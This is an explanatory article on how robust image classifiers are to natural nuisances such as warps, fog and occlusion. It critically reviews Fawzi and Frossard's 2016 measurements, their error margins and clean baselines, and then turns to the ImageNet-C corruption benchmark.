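# How robust image classifiers are to natural nuisance variation, and what that means for using them in hostile environments

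## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "truck" or "goldfinch", from a fixed list. The same object can look very different between photographs because the camera moves, the light changes, fog comes in or something blocks the view. A classifier is robust to such changes to the extent that it keeps giving the right label.

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, made a claim about this kind of robustness at the British Machine Vision Conference. The two researchers, then at the Swiss university EPFL, had tested leading classifiers on randomly distorted and partly covered images. Their claim has three parts:

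- a finding, that these classifiers were "only mildly robust to standard nuisances", a nuisance being a change to an image that leaves its correct label as it was;
- a call for researchers to spend more effort on robustness;
- a warning that weaknesses should come to light before anyone deploys classifiers "in possibly hostile environments".

The finding that classifiers are fragile and the call for extra effort appear in the same sentence, joined by "therefore". The warning about hostile environments comes several pages later, in a passage on face recognition. One of these parts could be right and another wrong. Classifiers could be fragile, but extra effort might still achieve little if no training method helped. Tests with random distortions may also be a poor guide to how a classifier performs when someone is trying to defeat it.

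### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The classifiers in the claim are deep neural networks. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network as a chain of layers that leads from an image to a prediction. A typical layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The last layer produces one score for every label on the list.

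A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a network has only three labels, and a photograph of a truck produces the scores 3 for "truck", 2 for "bus" and 0 for "shed". The powers are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability, here "truck". The probability it assigns to a label is its confidence in that label.

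A classifier can give the right answer with little confidence. If the score for "bus" rose from 2 to 2.9, the answer would still be "truck", but confidence in it would fall to about 0.51. Fawzi and Frossard based their measure on confidence in the correct label, whereas many other robustness tests count right answers. High confidence also doesn't guarantee that the object is on the list. The probabilities always add up to one, so even for a photograph of a boat, the classifier would divide all the probability among "truck", "bus" and "shed".

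### Training sets, test sets and ImageNet

The weights in those sums come from training. An algorithm runs a set of labelled photographs, called the training set, through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the correct label. The network might memorise these photographs, so engineers hold back others as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

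Much of the research on robustness uses ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Its most used subset covers 1,000 object classes and has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to ImageNet. The validation and test photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled them by hand. According to ImageNet's competition page, the organisers released the labels of a random 50,000 of these photographs as validation data and withheld the labels of the rest. Researchers can therefore score a classifier themselves on the validation images, and many published accuracy figures come from those images.

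Selecting test data at random makes a test fair, but it also makes the test data resemble the training data in every systematic respect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The training pictures show stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on them learns to classify by position. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, so no number of them would expose the fault, but its accuracy falls to chance when stars and moons can appear anywhere.

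If most photographs of trucks show them from the front, on a road and in daylight, a classifier can do well by relying on the radiator grille or the asphalt.

Rare conditions also have little effect on average accuracy. If 50 of 50,000 test images show fog, a classifier that gets all 50 wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point. At a foggy harbour, the same classifier would be useless for days at a time. Drenkow and colleagues point out more generally that a model can score well on average without coping with rare but important conditions.

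### Nuisance variables and distribution shift

Suppose a truck is photographed from the front in clear daylight, from behind, in fog, and with a wall hiding half of it. The correct label for all four photographs is "truck". Viewpoint, fog and partial occlusion are nuisance variables because they change the image without changing its correct label.

Drenkow and colleagues sort nuisances by whether they enter through the environment, the sensor or a later rendering step. Fog and the wall belong to the environment, the camera's position to the sensor, and compression losses to rendering. *OOD-CV* (2021), a set of test photographs, concentrates on five factors that people can annotate with reasonable effort: the object's shape, pose and texture, its surroundings, and the weather. These factors can vary independently, so a real scene may combine several, and the truck may be both in fog and half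 hidden.

Soatto and Chiuso (2014) point out in *Visual Representations* that what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Fog is a nuisance for a program that identifies vehicles, but a program that warns drivers about visibility has to detect fog and treat the vehicles as a nuisance.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use a stricter, statistical definition. A nuisance *n* affects the image but has no mutual information with the label *y*, written I(y; n) = 0, so knowing *n* does not help in guessing *y*. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on backgrounds. Moving a cow from a meadow to a beach does not change the label "cow", so the background is a nuisance in the everyday sense. But cows stand on grass more often than most things do, so grass carries some information about the label and does not meet the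 statistical definition. A network can use such a cue to do better in training and then make errors when the cue no longer holds.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. An image is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data in some relevant respect. Some authors, including Drenkow and colleagues, define shift more narrowly. Their example is a street-sign classifier built for one region. They count moving it to another country as a shift, because the signs, languages and landscape all change, but they count snow in Florida as a rare event within the original distribution. Under the wider definition, a winter with ten times the usual fog is also a shift.

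*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adds a distinction based on how researchers obtain their test images. A shift is "natural" if the images are unmodified and "synthetic" if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Photographing a truck in real fog therefore produces a natural shift, while using software to add fog to a clear photograph produces a synthetic one, even though the nuisance in both is fog.

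### Average and worst-case robustness

Average robustness is how well a classifier does when nuisances occur at random with stated probabilities, called the nuisance distribution. Worst-case robustness means that the classifier stays correct under every nuisance in an allowed set, however rare.

Let c(n) be 1 if the classifier labels the truck correctly under condition *n* and 0 if it does not, and let p(n) be the probability of that condition. Then, for this one truck:

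average robustness = the sum of p(n) × c(n) over all conditions

worst-case robustness = the smallest c(n) in the allowed set

Suppose the truck is in clear view 90% of the time, in fog 7% of the time and half hidden 3% of the time, and the classifier fails only when the truck is half hidden. Its average robustness is 0.90 + 0.07 + 0 = 0.97, and its worst-case robustness is 0. At a port where the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same classifier's average robustness falls to 0.80. An average therefore means little without the nuisance distribution used to compute it, which somebody had to choose.

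Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that testers rarely know the right distribution. They propose taking the lowest average over a set of admissible distributions. For the road and the port together, that is 0.80. They also prove that the lowest average never exceeds the average under any single distribution in the set and never falls below the worst case. If the set has no restrictions, the lowest average equals the worst case, because the set then includes, for example, a distribution in which the truck is half hidden 100% of the time.

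### Natural nuisances and computed pixel changes

Much of the literature on robustness deals with adversarial examples rather than natural variation such as fog or viewpoint. An adversarial example is an image with a small change computed to make a model fail. The attacker often uses the network's internals to work out how to change each pixel, and keeps the changes so small that a person may not notice them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe such changes as "classifier-tailored" and contrast them with common corruptions such as blur, snow and noise, which do not depend on the classifier under test.

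*Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness by whether an image is corrupted deliberately or changes naturally. The changes also differ in size. Fog can alter almost every pixel of the truck photograph by a large amount while the truck remains easy to recognise. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses a similar pair of images, showing one scene in sunshine and in snow, and a nuisance parameter that sets how far the weather changes. Adversarial research usually limits the size of each pixel change, which would exclude most such weather.

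Strictly, a computed pixel pattern also meets the definition of a nuisance, because the truck in the image is still a truck. But the 2016 claim is about geometric distortions and occlusions, which Fawzi and Frossard tested. They distinguished their method from work that looks for the smallest added pattern that can change a label.

Whether a change is natural or caused by an opponent is a separate question from whether it is an average or a worst case. Wang and colleagues note that random changes can come from sensor noise or from an unsophisticated attacker who tries noise until something works. An opponent can also use an ordinary occlusion, for example by parking behind a wall, without computing any changes to pixels.

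### Two senses of "hostile"

A hostile environment can be one with harsh physical conditions, such as fog, dust, glare or a vibrating camera. It can also be one where people want the classifier to fail. Fawzi and Frossard mean the second kind. Just before their warning, they describe intruders who exploit a face-recognition system's weakness to small occlusions to pass as someone else.

The EU's AI Act treats faults and deliberate attacks separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and it explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

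A truck half hidden by a wall looks the same to the camera whether the driver stopped there by chance or on purpose, but the two cases differ in how often that picture turns up. Fog does not become more frequent because a classifier fails in fog, so last year's weather records are a reasonable basis for a nuisance distribution. But once drivers learn that the wall defeats the camera, the 3% in the example above can become 100% for the trucks that matter. Harsh conditions and opponents can also coincide, since a smuggler can wait for fog.

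### Three readings of "only mildly robust"

Fawzi and Frossard set no threshold for "mildly", and the phrase can mean at least three things.

*Low accuracy.* The classifier gives too few right answers on the altered images, whatever it does on clean ones.

A *large drop* means that the classifier does much worse on altered images than on clean ones. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as this relative fall in accuracy.

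There is a gap between a classifier and people when the classifier fails on images that people still recognise. Hendrycks and Dietterich open with this comparison, noting that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people as they do classifiers. Fawzi and Frossard also begin with people's ability to recognise an object from any viewpoint or behind an obstacle.

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the readings can diverge. Suppose a buyer wants at least 70% accuracy in fog, a drop of no more than 10 percentage points, and a score within 10 points of human performance on the same images.

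| Invented case | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog | Drop | People in the same fog | Gap to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, moderate fog | 92% | 74% | 18 points | 93% | 19 points |
| Classifier B, moderate fog | 68% | 64% | 4 points | 93% | 29 points |
| Classifier A, thick fog | 92% | 57% | 35 points | 60% | 3 points |

In moderate fog, classifier A meets the buyer's accuracy requirement but fails the other two. Classifier B meets only the limit on the drop. In thick fog, classifier A meets only the comparison with people, because people can hardly see the truck either.

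For use in moderate fog, A is the better choice despite its larger drop, because accuracy matters most. A small drop can even be worthless. A program that guesses at random has no drop, because it does equally badly on clean and foggy images. But the size of the drop still matters, because a large one can be a warning about thicker fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that a classifier can make more errors overall and still degrade more gracefully, and Dünkel and colleagues add that it might then be preferable to one that degrades suddenly. If B still classified 60% of images correctly in thick fog, it would be more accurate than A there, and a buyer who had looked only at clean accuracy would not have expected that.

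Comparing a classifier with people helps to show whether an error comes from the classifier or the image. If people recognise a truck that the classifier misses, the image contains enough information, and better training might teach the classifier to use it. If people fail too, a better camera, a second viewpoint or a different kind of sensor may help.

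## The 2016 test with randomly drawn nuisances

Fawzi and Frossard measured average robustness by randomly altering handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs and recording how much confidence a classifier kept in the correct label. They also wrote a search procedure that finds likely alterations that make a classifier fail, and ran it on digits, photographs and faces. Both methods need only the classifier's output probabilities, so a tester can use them without knowing the network's internals.

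### Averaging confidence over random nuisances

A tester first decides which alterations to allow, such as shifting the whole image or covering part of it with a rectangle. A list of numbers, θ (theta), describes each alteration. For a shift, θ contains the horizontal and vertical distances moved. The tester then chooses the nuisance distribution, p(θ). For occlusion, Fawzi and Frossard suggest giving small covered areas a high probability and large ones a low probability.

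The distribution of nuisances can differ from image to image. For example, a ring looks the same after any rotation, so a test that limits visible change can allow larger rotations for a ring than for a truck.

The score for a single image *x* is μ(x) (mu):

μ(x) = the average confidence in the correct label when nuisances occur with probabilities p(θ)

In the earlier example of the truck on the road, the classifier's confidence in "truck" might be 0.98 in clear view, 0.80 in fog and 0.10 when the truck is half hidden.

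| Condition | Probability | Confidence in "truck" | Probability × confidence | Probability × (1 − confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.018 |
| Fog | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Half hidden | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.941 | 0.059 |

The score μ for this truck is 0.941, compared with 0.97 when only right answers count.

The global score ρ (rho) is the average of μ over all the images the classifier might receive. Like μ, it lies between 0 and 1.

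Real nuisances such as shifts can take infinitely many values, so nobody can add them all up as in the table. Fawzi and Frossard therefore used a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates the average from random samples. They picked M images at random, drew N random nuisances for each, and ran the altered images through the classifier. The estimate of ρ is the average of the N × M confidences. For photographs they used 200 images with 100 alterations each, or 20,000 classifications per network. For digits they used 1,000 images with 1,000 alterations each, or a million classifications per score.

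An average like this hides rare failures. If confidence in the half-hidden truck fell from 0.10 to zero, μ would drop only from 0.941 to 0.938. Fawzi and Frossard point this out, and it's the reason for their search procedure.

### A random walk towards errors

The search weights each nuisance by its probability multiplied by one minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A nuisance has a high weight if it is likely to occur and likely to cause an error. If we treat the classifier as picking labels at random according to its own probabilities, then by Bayes' rule these weights are proportional to the probability of each nuisance given that the classifier has made an error. In the truck example, the weights are 0.018, 0.014 and 0.027. Half-hidden views make up 3% of all views but 0.027/0.059, or about 46%, of the total weight.

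To draw nuisances in proportion to their weights, Fawzi and Frossard use the Metropolis algorithm, a method from 1953. It works as a random walk:

1. Start from a random nuisance.
2. Propose a nearby one by adding a small random change to each number in θ.
3. Divide the weight of the proposed nuisance by the weight of the current one.
4. Move if the ratio is at least 1. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
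5. Record the position and go back to step 2.

A proposal to move from the clear view to the half-hidden view has a ratio of 0.027/0.018 = 1.5, so the walk always accepts it. The reverse move has a ratio of two thirds, so the walk accepts it two thirds of the time. Over a long run, the walk spends about 46% of its time on the half-hidden view. The walk uses only these ratios, so the tester doesn't need to know the total weight.

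A simpler way to get the same samples is to draw nuisances from p(θ) and keep each one with a probability of one minus the confidence. But this keeps only a share 1 − μ of the draws, about one in 17 for the truck and one in 100 for an image with μ = 0.99. Fawzi and Frossard recommend the walk because it still works well when μ is close to 1, when errors are hardest to find by chance.

Successive positions in the walk resemble each other, so 1,000 steps yield far fewer than 1,000 independent examples. A walk with small steps can also stay in one cluster of errors and miss another far away. Fawzi and Frossard illustrated the method with shifts of a single digit. A shift has only two numbers, so they could map all the weights and overlay the samples, which fell in the high-weight areas. Such a map isn't possible for a complicated distortion, which can require dozens of numbers.

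A high weight also doesn't guarantee an error. If the classifier's confidence in the right label is 0.60, it still labels the image correctly, but the nuisance has a weight equal to 40% of its probability. Fawzi and Frossard therefore discarded every correctly labelled sample before choosing pictures to publish. Since all the published pictures were selected to show errors, their number doesn't show how common errors are.

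### Scores on handwritten digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Fawzi and Frossard altered them with affine transformations, which shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole image and take six numbers to describe. They drew these numbers from a bell-shaped distribution centred on "no change". A parameter α set the strength, with 100 for mild transformations, 50 for medium and 10 for severe. According to the supplement, transformations that change a digit's appearance only a little are more likely to be drawn, so the distribution differs from digit to digit.

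They tested two convolutional neural networks, a type of network that applies the same small filters all over an image. CNN-1 has one hidden layer and CNN-2 has two. They then added three common training techniques:

- Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in one late layer at each training step.
- Data augmentation, here a small random shift applied to 10% of the training images.
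- A spatial transformer, an extra small network that looks at the image and outputs an affine transformation, which the classifier can use to straighten the digit before labelling it.

| Network | Score, mild | Score, medium | Score, severe | Test error on clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.26% |
| + dropout | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.88% |
| + data augmentation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 1.04% |
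| + spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.93% |
| CNN-2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1.16% |
| + dropout | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.68% |
| + data augmentation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.09% |
| + spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.79% |

The rows are cumulative, so the "data augmentation" networks also use dropout. Fawzi and Frossard don't state this outright, but only this reading fits their comment that data augmentation lowered accuracy on clean digits. CNN-1's error with data augmentation was 1.04%, which is higher than the 0.88% with dropout alone but lower than the plain network's error.

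Dropout removed about 30% of CNN-1's errors on clean digits and 41% of CNN-2's, but changed no robustness score by more than 0.01. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that clean accuracy and robustness are different properties, because ordinary test images contain little of the variation that the transformations introduce.

Relative to the room for improvement, dropout raised CNN-1's robustness less than its clean accuracy. The comparison has to be relative because clean error fell by only 0.38 percentage points, and a change of that size would be lost in robustness scores with two decimals. Under medium transformations, CNN-1 scores 0.76, which is 0.24 short of perfect. If dropout had removed 30% of that shortfall, in proportion to the fall in clean error, the score would have risen to about 0.83, but it rose only to 0.77. An engineer who chose between these networks by clean accuracy would therefore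 have learned almost nothing about how they cope with a tilted digit. The extended abstract makes the slightly stronger claim that dropout "has no effect on the robustness", which scores with two decimals can't show.

Data augmentation and the spatial transformer improved the scores, most of all under severe transformations. Together they raised CNN-1's score from 0.31 to 0.52. The augmentation used only shifts, which are also part of the test, so we can't tell from the scores whether the network became any better at handling rotation or slant.

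The extra layer in CNN-2 also helped, by 0.04 to 0.07, when the networks had no other aids. With all three techniques in place, the two networks scored almost the same. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already found that depth and data augmentation increase invariance, the tendency of a classifier's answer to stay the same under transformation. It used a different measure, based on the smallest transformation that changes the label. Since the two methods agree, the findings on digits probably don't depend on how invariance is scored.

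### Scores on ImageNet photographs

The 2016 claim about leading classifiers is based on four networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. Two of them, VGG-16 and VGG-19, come from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which found that networks with 16 to 19 layers of weights were markedly more accurate than earlier designs. The other two are GoogLeNet, another deep network from 2014, and VGG-CNN-S, an older network with far fewer layers.

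For photographs, Fawzi and Frossard used piecewise affine transformations, dividing each image into cells and giving each cell its own affine transformation. The software sets these transformations by moving a regular grid of control points in random directions, with neighbouring points moving similarly. The result looks like a picture on a rubber sheet pulled gently in several places. A change of viewpoint or a flexible object can produce something similar, though the warp also bends the background.

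VGG-CNN-S scored 0.62, GoogLeNet 0.67, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 both 0.68. Since the shallowest network scored lowest, Fawzi and Frossard conclude that depth improves robustness here, as it did for digits. They also stress that these networks "correctly classify samples with confidence lower than 70%" even though the distortions are small. This figure is the main basis for calling the networks "only mildly robust".

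### The margin of error

How far could these scores be from the true values of ρ? Fawzi and Frossard prove that the estimate lies within a distance t of ρ with a probability above 1 − δ, as long as

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

where M is the number of images. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. It holds for any kind of nuisance, however many numbers describe it, provided that the tester draws fresh nuisances for every image.

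Solving for t gives the margin for a given number of images:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2M) )

For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689. With 200 photographs, t = √(3.689/400) ≈ 0.096. The guaranteed range is therefore about 0.58 to 0.78 for VGG-16 and 0.52 to 0.72 for VGG-CNN-S. These ranges overlap heavily, and the largest gap between any two of the four networks is 0.06.

This formula does not include N, the number of warps per photograph. Fawzi and Frossard also give a looser condition, which replaces M with N × M, for cases where the nuisance distribution is the same for every image, as it is for the photographs. With 200 × 100 = 20,000, the margin shrinks to about ±0.01, which would be small enough to separate VGG-CNN-S from the others. Fawzi and Frossard rely on this version when they say that values of N and M around 100 give very accurate estimates, and it is the only version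 in the extended abstract.

The looser condition is wrong for the way Fawzi and Frossard sampled. In the supplement, they treat all N × M confidences as independent because they draw the images and the nuisances independently of each other. But the confidences for 100 warped copies of one photograph all depend on that photograph. If it is easy for the network to classify, most of the 100 confidences will be high.

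The mistake is obvious when M = 1. Suppose a tester warps a single photograph of a goldfinch 20,000 times. The average would approach the score for that photograph, perhaps 0.95, and more warps would only estimate that score more precisely. A photograph of a lampshade might give 0.30. Yet the looser condition implies that the average for whichever photograph was chosen would almost certainly lie within 0.01 of the score for ImageNet as a whole.

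The condition on N × M does hold if every pair uses a new photograph and a new warp. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so Fawzi and Frossard could have warped 20,000 different photographs once each and reached a margin of ±0.01 with the same number of classifications. They would have lost the separate score for each image, which the global result doesn't need.

The figure of ±0.096 is a guarantee for the worst possible data, so the actual error is probably smaller. With an average of 0.68, the scores of individual photographs would vary most if each were either 0 or 1, which would give a standard error of 0.033 and an ordinary 95% margin of about ±0.065. Scores between 0 and 1 would narrow the margin further, but Fawzi and Frossard report no measure of spread. They also don't say whether all four networks received the same 200 photographs. If so, an easy photograph would have raised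 all four scores, and the differences between networks would be more reliable than the scores. VGG-CNN-S may well have the lowest true score, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish that.

The digit scores are more reliable. The stricter formula applies to them too, because the distribution of transformations depends on the digit, but with 1,000 digits the margin is about ±0.043. CNN-1's rise from 0.30 to 0.52 under severe transformations is much larger than that. CNN-2's advantage over CNN-1 is not much larger than the margin, so the evidence that depth helps is that the advantage is consistent across three transformation strengths and agrees with the 2015 result. Neither margin covers differences between training runs. A network can perform slightly better or worse each time it is trained, and there is only one set of scores for each network.

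### Whether 0.68 is a low score

Fawzi and Frossard give no ImageNet score for unaltered photographs in either the main text or the supplement. ImageNet is hard even without any warping, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the score of 0.68 and a perfect 1 comes from the warps.

The closest available comparison is the networks' published accuracy on clean images. The *Pretrained models* page for MatConvNet, a MATLAB software library, lists ImageNet validation error rates for versions of all four networks.

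| Network | Score on warped photographs | Published clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-CNN-S | 0.62 | 63.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.68 | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 0.68 | 71.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.67 | 65.8% |

The scores on warped photographs are within four points of the clean accuracies, and GoogLeNet's warped score is higher than its clean accuracy. According to MatConvNet, this version of GoogLeNet is weaker than it should be, perhaps because a group at Princeton trained it with different settings from Google's. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports an error of 31.3% for a pre-trained GoogLeNet, or 68.7% accuracy, which would put the warped score slightly below the clean accuracy. Small differences in how software crops and resizes the images can also shift the results noticeably, according to MatConvNet, so gaps of a few points mean little.

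The table also undermines the conclusion about depth. The deeper networks score higher on warped photographs, but they are also more accurate on clean ones. VGG-16 scores 0.06 higher than VGG-CNN-S on warped images and is 8.2 percentage points more accurate on clean ones. Depth may have made the networks better at recognising objects in general without making them less sensitive to warping.

There is a further complication, since the table sets average confidence beside accuracy. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that labels to which it gives 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, and so on for every other level. For each image it assigns 0.7 to one label, 0.2 to another and 0.1 to a third. Its answers are right 70% of the time. But its average confidence in the correct label is

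0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54

This classifier would score 0.54 on unaltered photographs. A score below 0.70 therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is fragile, and a network with about 71% accuracy on unaltered photographs could easily score below 0.68 on them.

Inferring accuracy from the score is just as uncertain. A classifier that always gave the correct label a confidence of 0.68 would be right every time. One that gave the correct label a confidence of 1 on 36% of images, and just under 0.50 on the others, where it narrowly favored a wrong label, would also average about 0.68. Without the individual confidences, a score of 0.68 is compatible with any accuracy from about 36% to 100%.

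None of this proves that the networks were robust. If the 200 photographs happened to be easy, the true score for VGG-16 could be as low as 0.58, and the warps might then have lowered its score a good deal. Running the same 200 photographs through the networks unwarped would have settled the matter and taken 200 extra classifications per network.

This is less of a problem for the MNIST digits, because their scores at three transformation strengths can be compared with each other. The best network's score fell from 0.96 under mild transformations to 0.53 under severe ones. That is a real decline, though MNIST is a much simpler task than recognising objects in photographs.

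The same numbers show that μ "strongly depends" on the choice of nuisance distribution, as Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge. The best digit network would look robust in a test with only mild transformations and fragile in one with only severe ones. For photographs they tried a single strength, which they describe as "sufficiently small" without giving a size, and they had no data on how often such distortions occur in real use. Later definitions of probabilistic robustness are meant to reduce this dependence on the tester's choice of distribution.

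No panel of people labelled the altered images either. A random transformation can change the correct label, as when a 6 turns far enough to become a 9. Under severe transformations, some digits may have been hard for anyone to read, in which case even an ideal classifier could not have scored close to 1. Without human labels, we also cannot tell how far the four ImageNet networks fell behind human viewers.

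The photograph scores don't support "only mildly robust" in any of its likely meanings, because Fawzi and Frossard didn't report accuracy on the warped photographs, measure a drop from clean ones or compare the networks with people. Calling the networks "state-of-the-art" was also slightly generous by September 2016. MatConvNet's list includes ResNet-152, a 2015 network whose clean error of 23.0% is well below that of any of the four networks.

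*The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review article by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), nonetheless states the claim more strongly. It cites the 2016 experiments as showing that leading networks are "unstable" to complex perturbations, without giving a clean baseline. Fawzi is more careful in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Robust image classification* (2016), where he writes that the methods measure how much invariance a network gains from extra layers or from transformed training images, and that they identify "weak spots". The digit scores and the search results support most of that description.

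### The errors that the search found

The random walk is better evidence of weakness than the scores, because one clear example proves that a failure exists, even without a clean baseline or margin of error.

On digits, Fawzi and Frossard ran the walk on CNN-2 with all three added techniques, the network that had averaged 0.96 under mild transformations. The walk still found mild transformations that caused errors. Slightly different changes to one handwritten 2 made the network classify it as a 7, an 8 or a 3. The researchers judged that a person could easily identify these digits. The walk thus exposed several separate faults that the average score did not show.

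The errors on photographs vary widely in seriousness. After warping, all four networks labelled a kite (the bird of prey) as a vulture, and a white wolf as either an Arctic fox or a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. Many people would hesitate over the same pairs. Fawzi and Frossard noticed that the warp had changed the shape of the wolf's nose, and inferred that the networks use the nose to tell these animals apart. The networks also labelled a warped image of a Gyromitra, a wrinkled brown mushroom, as a hen or a cock. Fawzi and Frossard remark that the warp had made the mushroom look like a hen, so it is debatable whether such a change still counts as a nuisance.

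By contrast, after a relatively small warp to the lampshade image, VGG-CNN-S labelled it a sea slug, VGG-16 a necklace, VGG-19 a soap dispenser and GoogLeNet a goblet. Fawzi and Frossard suspect that the networks made too little use of the surrounding scene, since a room with a lamp looks nothing like a sea slug's habitat. They didn't test this explanation, for example by changing the background while keeping the lampshade the same. Relying more on context would also carry a risk, as the cow on the beach shows.

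These pictures are a small selection from the errors that remained after filtering, so they can't show how often such mistakes would happen. They are still more relevant than arbitrary failures, because the sampling procedure favours nuisances that are likely under the chosen distribution. Fawzi and Frossard suggest that engineers could retrain a classifier on the images the walk finds. They didn't try this, so the 2016 experiments offer no direct evidence of how much it would help.

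For faces, Fawzi and Frossard used VGG-Face, a recognition network from 2015. They blacked out three rectangles in each photograph and used the walk to search for positions and sizes that made the network name the wrong person. Relatively small rectangles were enough to cause mistakes, including some that hardly any human viewer would make. In many cases, a rectangle over the nose changed the answer. This result led them to warn about intruders and hostile environments.

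The 2016 test supports the warning only in part. The paper shows example pictures for VGG-Face but gives no robustness score, so the share of small occlusions that cause a misidentification is unknown. The occluding boxes were also added digitally to image files, whereas a person in front of a camera would have to wear or hold something, and its position and appearance would change as the person moved.

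The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who wants to escape recognition succeeds if the system returns any wrong name, which is the kind of error the walk was designed to find. An intruder who wants to pass as a particular employee needs the system to return that employee's name. This is harder, and the experiment did not measure how often small boxes could achieve it. The walk also requires the network's confidence after every step, which a company testing its own system has but an intruder usually does not.

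## Tests on digitally corrupted photographs

The 2016 photograph scores covered one kind of alteration at one strength and had no clean baseline. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a test set that fills these gaps. They made it by running ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through software that adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. Testers can therefore score a classifier on the original and damaged versions of each photograph.

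### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in dim light; shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles; and impulse noise, a scatter of wrong-coloured pixels.
- Blur: an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera, and a camera rushing towards its subject.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
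- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, from negligible to "pulverizing". That makes 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in all. Random details, such as the shape of the fog cloud, vary from photograph to photograph.

The original and corrupted versions of a photograph differ only in the corruption, so any change in the classifier's prediction must come from it. Testing at graded severities also shows where a classifier starts to fail. Photographs taken in real fog offer neither advantage, because the light and the traffic will also have changed since the clear photograph was taken.

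Digital corruptions are less realistic than natural ones. ImageNet-C creates fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, and lays it over a flat photograph. Real fog thickens with distance, so it hides a far truck more than a near one, and drivers switch on their headlights in it. A good score in simulated fog is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier will work in a foggy harbour.

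ImageNet-C also lacks occlusions, shifts and rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Fawzi and Frossard had tested all three. ImageNet-C's elastic corruption is the closest match to their rubber-sheet warp.

### Corruption error

The standard score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each type of corruption:

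corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

Dividing a classifier's errors on each type of corruption by AlexNet's makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 types, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

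In this example, the clean error rates are those of AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, but the fog figures are invented.

| Error rate | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Newer network | 23.9% | 30% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 260 |

The newer network's corruption error for fog is 260/350, or 74%. This isn't its error rate, which averages 52% over the five severities.

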